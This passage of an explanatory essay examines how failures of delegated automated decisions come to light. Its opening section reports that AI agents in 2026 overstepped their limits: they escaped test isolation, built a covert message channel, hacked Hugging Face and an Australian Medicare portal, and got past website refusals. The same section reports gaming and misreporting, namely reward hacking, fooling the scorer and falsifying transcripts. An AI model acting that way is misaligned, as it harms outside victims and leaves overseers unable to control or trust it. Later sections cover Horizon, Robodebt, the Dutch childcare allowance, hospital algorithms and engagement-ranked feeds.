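Wu's figures are limited by the same problem. The assistant began running in early March and the last incident in the study dates from 2 June, so Wu could not have recorded a failure that stayed hidden for longer than about three months. The 60-day failure is fairly close to that limit, and the study omits any failure that was still hidden when it ended.

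## Sudden AI agent failures of 2025 and 2026 and who found them

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. These failures should have been among the easiest to notice, because they were abrupt, crossed a clear line and gave the victims good reason to complain. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, noticed its break-in within three days, but the Australian government learned of its own from an email 84 days after it happened.

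### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran them in an environment supposed to have no open route to the internet. OpenAI says in a technical report published on 26 August that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model in the company's own tests. ExploitGym's developers think some tasks may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass.

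OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they discovered that a server that supplied them with software packages could also carry messages. They used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do and how they misbehave. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which they thought might hold material related to the tests. From 11 to 13 July they ran commands on its live systems, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private collections of code.

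Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. The agents' last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. Staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They did not know which model had carried out the intrusion.

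OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's package server, but staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this discovery his favourite detail of the case. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

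SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes OpenAI as supplying the part of the account that Hugging Face could not. Hugging Face might have worked it out alone, since it had the server's address. But a victim can rarely count on an attacker that is investigating the same incident and willing to share findings.

### The warnings OpenAI had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had its own signs that something was wrong with its agents, but missed several and failed to act on others.

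| Date in 2026 | Sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents keep using the board through June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity inside the research network | Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run can continue |
| 4 to 5 July | The package server fails under the agents' traffic | Staff find that agents have taken control of it, rebuild it and close the routes they used |
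| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, a day after the tests resume | They break into Hugging Face three days later |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flags unusual activity on the server | Staff stop the ExploitGym tests and find the link to Hugging Face |

The outage of 4 July was highly visible, and OpenAI's staff soon knew that agents had taken over the server. But the company says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered. Staff on call in June had already seen the board, but that information had not reached the people who could have recognised the larger problem, so the company repaired the server and restarted the tests. Knight Capital had made a similarly narrow repair after its smaller trading error in 2011.

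OpenAI now runs software that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misconduct. The company says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own system, and doing so after it knew what to look for.

### A slow failure behind the sudden one

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the records of millions of past runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe and exploit the agents' surroundings had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to read the hidden program and copied it exactly, and the training process rewarded the copy.

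The training score was a proxy for solving problems in the intended way. Once agents could earn a good score by copying, OpenAI could not tell from the score alone whether a rise meant better work or better cheating. This drift was silent until agents with unusual hacking skills carried the habit into another company's systems. An agent that had learned to cheat at writing sales forecasts would have had no reason to break in anywhere, and its owner might never have checked for cheating.

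### How much the records could settle

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. From these they could date the first message, identify the agent that coordinated much of the work and estimate how many agents took part. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from the agent's logs in a code sandbox, an isolated space for running programs, according to a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Few people who investigate automated decisions have this much evidence.

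Even these records had gaps. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's figure unless the two describe different records. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report discloses any important removals.

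OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because protecting the answers better would do little to stop agents that were targeting the scorer. Within days, investigators had established which company's agents were responsible, but they still disagreed about why the agents did it, despite having thousands of pages of the agents' reasoning.

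### The Australian Medicare portal

Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then took public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

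Nobody in Australia noticed when an OpenAI agent hacked a government website. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the system repeatedly refused the agent, which then found a way around. Public websites refuse requests all the time, so these refusals would hardly have stood out as warnings.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. Business Today's *US agencies hit as OpenAI bots bypass website security controls* reports that the attack on Hugging Face prompted this wider review. If Hugging Face had also missed its intruder, OpenAI would have had much less reason to look for others.

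OpenAI then took another month to warn the Australian government. On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email was sent. Albanese made the break-in public on 24 September, Australian time. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

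The table shows the number of days from the start of each break-in. The first column covers the takeover of OpenAI's own package server, in which the company was both the delegator and the victim.

| Stage | OpenAI's package server | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 26 June | 11 July | 19 June |
| First sign that somebody noticed | Day 1, OpenAI's monitoring tool | By day 2, Hugging Face's monitoring | By day 54, OpenAI's review |
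| Victim knew of the break-in | Day 9 | By day 2 | Day 84 |
| Somebody traced it to OpenAI's agents | Day 9 | Day 9 | By day 54 |
| Public knew | August | Day 5, and OpenAI's part on day 10 | Day 97 |

All three break-ins were sudden, so the differences come from who was watching. Hugging Face had software looking for intruders and people ready to respond, while Services Australia depended on the organisation whose agent had caused the harm. Hugging Face published what it knew three days after the agents' last action. The Australian public had to wait for OpenAI to search its records and send an email, and then for officials to read it and pass it on.

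### Cases that came to light later

OpenAI's review found more cases in September. Its agents had reached public information on two websites of the SEC, the US share-trading regulator, in ways the company had not intended, and had used login details found online to collect public data from the Census Bureau. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive describing the review as "extensive and ongoing".

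Transluce, an outside research group, found another case, in which an agent that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. Transluce also found signs of activity on other federal and state systems, but said it could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. Records can therefore show a sudden, unauthorised visit to a government website without making clear who owns the AI. The owner may be able to settle the question by checking its own records.

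The review also found at least 53 cases in which agents had sent ChatGPT users' private images to outside parties. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but not to have their images shared this way. Each case was a separate event with an identifiable victim, but the victims would have seen no sign of it on their screens and could not complain until OpenAI told them.

Google's Gemini model reached the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026, bzh.life reports. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst.

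Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) describes a much smaller case outside the laboratories. An Australian asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to book him a gym session at a busy time, and it exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system. Most people who give an assistant a task like this have no reason to ask how it got the booking, and they have no security team to review millions of past runs.

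### What changed afterwards

OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, responded quickly. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. It also began restricting outside connections from its research systems to a short list of approved destinations, moved risky work into stronger isolation, and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to cover training and testing.

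OpenAI has also changed its rule for alarms. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, on-call staff saw no need to stop a run whose agents were misusing a server. Under the new rule, they would need a good reason to let it continue.

After the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reports that the Medicare case has strengthened the government's argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

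These responses support the expectation that organisations and outsiders react to a failure they can see and trace. They are weaker evidence that visible failures restrain delegation. OpenAI's lasting changes are mostly better barriers, alarms and training methods, and several of them involve more delegation. Software reads the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI plans to have its own models test its defences continuously. That may well be sensible, since no human team could read the output of thousands of agents. But OpenAI responded to this failure by supervising delegation more closely, with more AI, rather than by delegating less.

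Market losses played little part in OpenAI's response. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products, so a customer choosing between AI companies would have noticed no difference in service. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems because of another company's tests. OpenAI acted because it was alarmed by what it found and because of publicity and pressure from governments. The publicity and government pressure depended on somebody disclosing the incident.

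### How many delegated decisions look like this

Most of these failures happened in training or testing, and the attack on Hugging Face happened while safeguards were deliberately reduced. In follow-up tests, OpenAI found that agents running with the instructions and software it uses in its products were sometimes more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Those results are preliminary and come from the company itself. If they hold up, break-ins like these will be much rarer among the agents that businesses use.

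These failures were also unusually easy to detect because computers check permissions automatically. Software can raise an alarm when an agent opens a file it has no right to open, without anyone judging whether the agent's decision was good. But when a company lets a system refuse refunds, set prices or reject job applicants, a bad decision uses the same permission as a good one, so these checks don't catch it. The refund system in the earlier example wrongly turned away thousands of customers without exceeding its authority.

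Outside victims can help expose a failure only if they recognise the harm. Hugging Face employed specialists to find intruders, but few refused customers have such help. When an agent makes an error but reports success, the error may not reach anyone who knows enough to object.

Further delegation can also remove the limits that trigger alarms. Suppose the kitchen equipment company lets an agent pay refunds of up to $100. If the agent tries to refund $5,000 for a saucepan, the payment system blocks the refund and records the attempt, and a manager sees it that day. But the limit also blocks genuine refunds on expensive ovens, and customers complain about the wait while a rival pays at once. The company raises the limit to $10,000 to speed up refunds. The agent is no worse than before, but the next $5,000 saucepan refund goes through as an ordinary payment, and the company learns of it only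 if somebody checks the accounts against the orders.

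## Automated decisions that did harm for years

Unlike a wrong refund that looks like an ordinary payment, a wrong demand for money gives someone outside the company a reason to complain. In the UK, Australia and the Netherlands, automated systems helped public bodies demand money from people who often knew at once that something was wrong and said so. Even so, about five years or more passed between the first warning inside each organisation and the first official finding against it.

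| | UK: Horizon | Australia: Robodebt | Netherlands: childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning inside | By 1999 | Late 2014 | Late 2012 |
| First official finding | 2019, High Court | 2019, Federal Court, after private tribunal rulings from 2017 | 2017, National Ombudsman |
| Years between | About 20 | About 5 | About 5 |
| People harmed | About 14,000 compensated so far | From 381,000 to over 500,000, depending on the count | Tens of thousands of parents, in dispute |
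| Who forced it open | Postmasters, journalists, MPs, a judge | Benefit recipients, their lawyers, tribunal members | Parents, the Ombudsman, two MPs, journalists |

### Horizon: missing money that was never missing

Self-employed postmasters run most British post offices under contract. Between 1999 and early 2002, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in every branch. Horizon recorded each transaction and worked out how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If a postmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the shortfall as a real loss and held the postmaster liable.

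Software faults sometimes made Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. If Horizon recorded a £2,000 deposit twice, a postmaster with £6,000 in the safe would see £8,000 on the screen. Recounting the cash wouldn't reveal the error. She would need to find the duplicate in the transaction records, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the most detailed ones.

From 2000 to 2013 the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute people in England and Wales, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland relied on them too. From 2000, English criminal courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't, which favoured whoever controlled the computer. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that prosecutors wrongly charged around 1,000 people, some of whom went to prison. Thousands more repaid losses that had never occurred. Scottish Legal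 News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. A number of Post Office staff, some of them senior, also knew or should have known. Yet for practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as Horizon reached their branches, and their complaints grew louder over the years.

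In 2009, the magazine Computer Weekly told the stories of seven postmasters, and postmasters formed a campaign group. The Post Office later brought in independent investigators, Second Sight, but dismissed them in 2015. Its chief lawyer sent the magazine a threatening letter that year, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. When about 555 people sued, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them. In 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main claims without reservation.

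A television drama then made the case famous and greatly sped up compensation, which had exceeded £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026. The publicity also drew attention to Capture, older software that some branches had used between 1992 and 2000. A 2024 report by the consulting firm Kroll found that Capture was probably faulty too, but few people had reason to re-examine it until Horizon's faults became public. Williams first assumed that the current version of Horizon was much more reliable than its predecessors, but later evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters made him less sure.

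### Robodebt: a year's pay spread evenly

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, some dating back to 2010–11. The computers carried out the calculation officials had chosen, but it was the wrong one for the purpose. The scheme had no software fault like Horizon's.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records usually showed annual earnings, so the scheme divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's pay for every fortnight. Officials called this income averaging. It works for people with steady pay but not for many others.

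In an example with invented figures, a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She correctly claims nothing while she works, then A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$6,500 in total. The system averages her earnings to A$800 a fortnight over the year, which would cut the benefit to A$150. It calculates that she was overpaid A$350 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her A$4,550. She owes nothing, but to show it she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

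Cases like hers were easy to foresee. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, examined the welfare department's data for a public inquiry. Recipients of Newstart and Youth Allowance made up 75% of those affected. Whiteford explains in The Conversation that between 20% and 40% of people on these benefits had earnings while they received them.

Government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, also rejected it. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal against them, which would have led to a more public hearing. When the department lost a case, it could cancel that debt and continue the scheme. In 2019, when a recipient took her debt to the Federal Court, the government reduced it to zero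 before a judge could rule. A second recipient's case that year led the court to declare a debt based on averaging unlawful.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several oversight bodies looked into the scheme while it was running. Their involvement didn't stop it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a 2023 post on the law blog barnoldlaw, reports that the inquiry's final report made damning comments about the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, which were supposed to protect the public.

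Estimates of the harm differ partly because people count different things. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business counts A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, including money the government demanded but never collected. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

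### The Dutch childcare allowance

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance and expects them to pay part of the cost. If a parent had received €10,000 and paid slightly too little of her own share, the office could demand the whole €10,000 back, even though the money had gone to the nursery. It could do the same over a missing signature. Poorer families received larger allowances, so they also tended to get the largest demands.

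*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report on a parliamentary inquiry, explains that the law did not explicitly require this "all or nothing" rule. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the tax office to judge each case on its merits, though he thought the strict reading could be defended. The office chose the strict reading, and the country's highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019.

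After the media exposed a Bulgarian gang in 2013 that had obtained benefits with false addresses, the Dutch tax office made more checks before it paid. A risk model trained on correct and incorrect applications used several dozen indicators to pick out suspect cases, which staff then checked by hand. The Dutch data protection agency found in 2020 that the model had discriminated by using Dutch citizenship as an indicator. Separately, the tax office admitted that it had singled out some 11,000 families as dual nationals, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). An anti-fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider, without first looking at each family.

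Between 2012 and 2019 the office decided that 25,000 to 35,000 people had acted with malice or gross negligence. That label denied them an affordable repayment plan, so some faced the seizure of their cars or the forced sale of their homes. When officials checked a random sample in 2020, they found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of that year, in some cases because nobody had properly recorded a reason. At that error rate, ten randomly chosen files would have had a 98% chance of including at least eight unjustified labels, so anyone with access to the files could have discovered the problem in an afternoon.

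Officials warned a minister in late 2012 that full repayment in one case would have far-reaching consequences. In March 2017 a senior specialist at the tax office admitted in a memo that the office had made mistakes and argued for compensation. Managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. When the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, ministers regarded it as an isolated case. The next month the responsible minister told parliament that he had no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

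The members of parliament Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt kept asking questions; DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020) counts them among the families' most prominent campaigners. Journalists from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pressed the tax office for answers. In June 2019 the office's leaders accepted that they had wrongly treated the families in the Ombudsman's case as potential fraudsters, and that summer they learned of similar cases.

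The number of parents they harmed is still uncertain. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the tax office wrongly treated as deliberate frauds, which excludes others who suffered only from the repayment rule. The government told the Dutch senate that it had paid more than €1.7 billion in compensation by the end of 2025, at an average of about €40,400, which implies about 42,000 recognised victims (Eerste Kamer, 2026). But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of those paid were not really victims. If NRC is right, the government twice failed to distinguish the people it had harmed from those it hadn't. Officials had warned about the wrong payments too, but senior civil servants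 and politicians ignored them while genuine victims waited longer for help, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

### Two hospital algorithms that outsiders tested

Two prediction tools used in US hospitals had serious weaknesses that most of their users had not noticed. Patients could not complain because they had no way of knowing what a better tool would have done for them.

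*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that chose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care, so the software underestimated their need. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The paper calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

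The software predicted cost accurately for both groups, so checking its cost predictions would not have revealed the fault. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with actual illness in the patients' medical records. The manufacturer then reproduced the result on its own data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84% in a test. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

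Epic, which sells medical record systems, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised alerts for 18% of the stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. It scored 0.63 for how well it ranked patients by risk, where guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. Doctors recognise many cases of sepsis without the software, so a missed alert often had no visible consequence.

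Epic objected that the hospital should have adjusted the model to its own patients first. In 2022, Epic released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. In 2024, another Michigan study suggested that part of the original model's apparent skill came from doctors' suspicions. Among predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood test for infection, the model ranked patients who developed sepsis above those who didn't in only 53% of comparisons.

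### Why thousands of complaints did not become evidence

Horizon's victims were scattered across the country, one or two to a branch. If 10,000 branches each had a false shortfall once in ten years, the Post Office would see 1,000 a year, but a postmaster would see one in a decade and might well suspect an assistant, or herself. Only the Post Office was in a position to notice how many people had the same problem, and many postmasters later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else had it.

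All three organisations also blamed the people they had harmed. A person accused of theft or fraud by an official may pay quietly to avoid disgrace. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), from a later inquiry, quotes a victim who said most people around her never knew about her situation because she was ashamed of it. The accusations also made other people less likely to believe victims' complaints, since a real fraudster would also deny wrongdoing.

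Meanwhile the operators' figures could look better as the harm grew, because the operators recorded much of it as income. The law firm Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) says that the Post Office gained millions of pounds from postmasters who repaid false shortfalls and simply noted the profit. Australia adopted Robodebt to improve the budget. The Dutch tax office received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recoup the money every year by cutting wrongly paid benefits, and the 2024 inquiry concluded that such targets encouraged staff to look for fraud even where there was none.

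Operators also controlled the evidence. Courts and journalists usually had to argue from single cases, while the operator held the records that could have shown a pattern and could choose what to release. The Dutch tax office often sent parliament incomplete, inaccurate or late information. Tribunal rulings against Robodebt were not published, so other recipients could not cite them. Horizon became hard to defend only when hundreds of postmasters pooled their cases and a court could compel the Post Office and Fujitsu to hand over documents.

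### Faults nobody knew about and faults people denied

Neither the users of the hospital algorithms nor, it seems, their makers had measured the harm the algorithms did. Better measurement solved that part of the problem. In the cost case, the manufacturer cooperated once researchers showed it the result. In the sepsis case, Epic disputed the criticism but eventually changed its product.

More monitoring would have made less difference at the Post Office, where people already knew that Horizon could show losses that had not occurred. The accounts alone did not reveal the failure, but postmasters and some engineers were reporting it. The 20-year delay came from the refusal to accept what they said, not from the time needed to detect a faint signal in noisy data. Robodebt was also mostly a denied failure, because the lawyers' advice existed before the first debt notice went out.

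The Dutch case falls between the two. Officials knew that individual demands were ruinous, but the 2020 inquiry found that ministers long had a "blind spot" about the scale, and that the two ministries involved each left the problem to the other. The ministers were describing their own conduct and may have conveniently forgotten some of what they knew, but the inquiry also found that new ministers took office without hearing about earlier warnings.

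### What people did and what the software did

Horizon produced false figures, but people at the Post Office decided to treat them as proof, prosecute colleagues and resist for years when others questioned the data. Robodebt's averaging is simple enough to do by hand. In the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal.

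In the Netherlands, people made the worst decisions. The model only selected cases, and staff then reviewed each one. Their review gave little protection because they assumed from the start that the parents were probably dishonest. A 2016 proposal would have labelled everyone who owed more than €3,000 as malicious or grossly negligent without any check, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. Nobody has established whether the office adopted it.

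Automation still made the harm worse. It let a few officials act against very many people they never met, and it made a contestable claim look like a neutral calculation. When parliament designed the Dutch benefits system in 2005, the government rejected a hardship clause, arguing in effect that the tax office had to work like a machine. A clerk who handled one family at a time might have applied the same rule just as strictly, but she would have found the result harder to overlook.

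None of these organisations had a competitor that could have benefited from its mistakes. A parent could not claim the allowance from another tax office, so it took courts, elected politicians and the press to stop the harm. The public reaction to the Dutch scandal led the benefits service to stop intensive checks in 2020, and it began to bring them back in stages only in 2025, as Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports. The service paid out about €20.7 billion in 2024, and the government says it cannot put a figure on how much of its spending goes to fraud and error.

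## Engagement-ranked feeds as a slow and disputed failure

The Post Office and the Dutch tax office had no competitors, and most of the people they harmed knew that something was wrong. Social media companies compete hard for users' time and record almost everything users do. Yet ten years after Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, researchers still disagree about whether ranking harms people.

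### How a feed chooses its posts

Early social media feeds showed a user posts from the accounts she followed, newest first. Most large platforms now use a ranker, a program that selects and orders posts separately for each user. It collects candidate posts, often including some from accounts she doesn't follow. For each post, it predicts how likely she is to react in various ways. Companies call these reactions engagement. The ranker multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest scores first.

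Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying, watching a video and staying on a post for at least two minutes.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. X (formerly Twitter) weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The table applies that weight to two posts with invented probabilities.

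| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of her new kitchen | 10% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154 |
| A stranger's insult to the user's political party | 2% | 1% | 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.290 |

The ranker shows the insult first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. The formula counts her reply as a sign of interest, even if it is an angry objection.

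Engagement-ranked feeds delegate decisions on a huge scale. If 100 million people each see 200 posts a day, the ranker fills 20 billion places a day that an editor or the users would otherwise fill. Staff choose the weights and test new versions on random groups of users, but they can't review the individual choices.

Engagement is a proxy for what users value. Platforms rely on it because it is easy to measure, according to Ziv Epstein, who is quoted in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*. A company can see within days that a new version of its ranker has reduced viewing time, but it has no comparable record of whether users sleep worse, think less of their neighbours or regret the time they spent scrolling.

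Any harm would also be spread thinly across many posts and people. A badly chosen post wastes a few seconds of a user's time, so she has no reason to complain. If thousands of such posts gradually change her mood or opinions, she can't say what day it happened. Some of the harm may fall on people who never open the app, such as a relative she quarrels with or a voter who lives with the result of an election.

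### What rankers pick and what users ask for

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranker with 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants read both sets in a mixed order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because both sets were collected for the same person at the same moment, the comparison separates the ranker's effect from that person's choice of accounts to follow.

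The ranked tweets were angrier and more partisan. Among political tweets, 46% of the ranked ones expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% of the chronological ones. Readers also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. A user who read 20 political tweets would see about nine hostile ones instead of seven or eight, and would be unlikely to notice the difference because she sees only one feed.

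Participants rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than tweets in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked feed's political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranked feed also kept people on the platform for longer.

The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and less partisanship, but almost entirely because people had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving users what they ask for might therefore please them more without making politics calmer, although each person had only about 20 tweets to choose from.

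The audit covered two weeks, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) independently found that the ranker amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 806 users' feeds and found that ranking favoured right-leaning accounts, whether the reader was a Democrat or a Republican. The advantage disappeared once they allowed for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, who owned the platform, had replied to it or reposted it. Ranking may simply have favoured agitation and closeness to Musk, which right-leaning accounts had more of. In a subset of 376 users, Musk's posts appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones.

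Epstein and colleagues studied personal values instead of political hostility. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 US users of X how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which the ranker favoured them, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse).

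Posts from accounts people chose to follow scored 0.30, so they broadly matched their followers' values. The ranker's preferences among those posts scored −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the score for Republicans was slightly positive. These relationships are weak, but users misjudged them. On average, supporters of both parties thought the ranker leaned slightly towards their values.

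Replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the link was much weaker for replies, and slightly negative among Democrats. If a Democrat replies to argue, the ranker may learn to show her more of what she argues with. The researchers say they haven't tested this explanation directly. They had 961 recorded reactions from 149 people, and replies made up about 7% of engagement, so the finding may rest on as few as 65 replies. The claim in Stanford University's article that users engage more with content they disagree with is too broad, since the opposite was true of likes and reposts.

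*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users set weights on the values they wanted to see in their feeds. The resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also clearly distinguished posts that attract reactions from posts that belong at the top of an ideal feed.

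### How ranking can feed on itself

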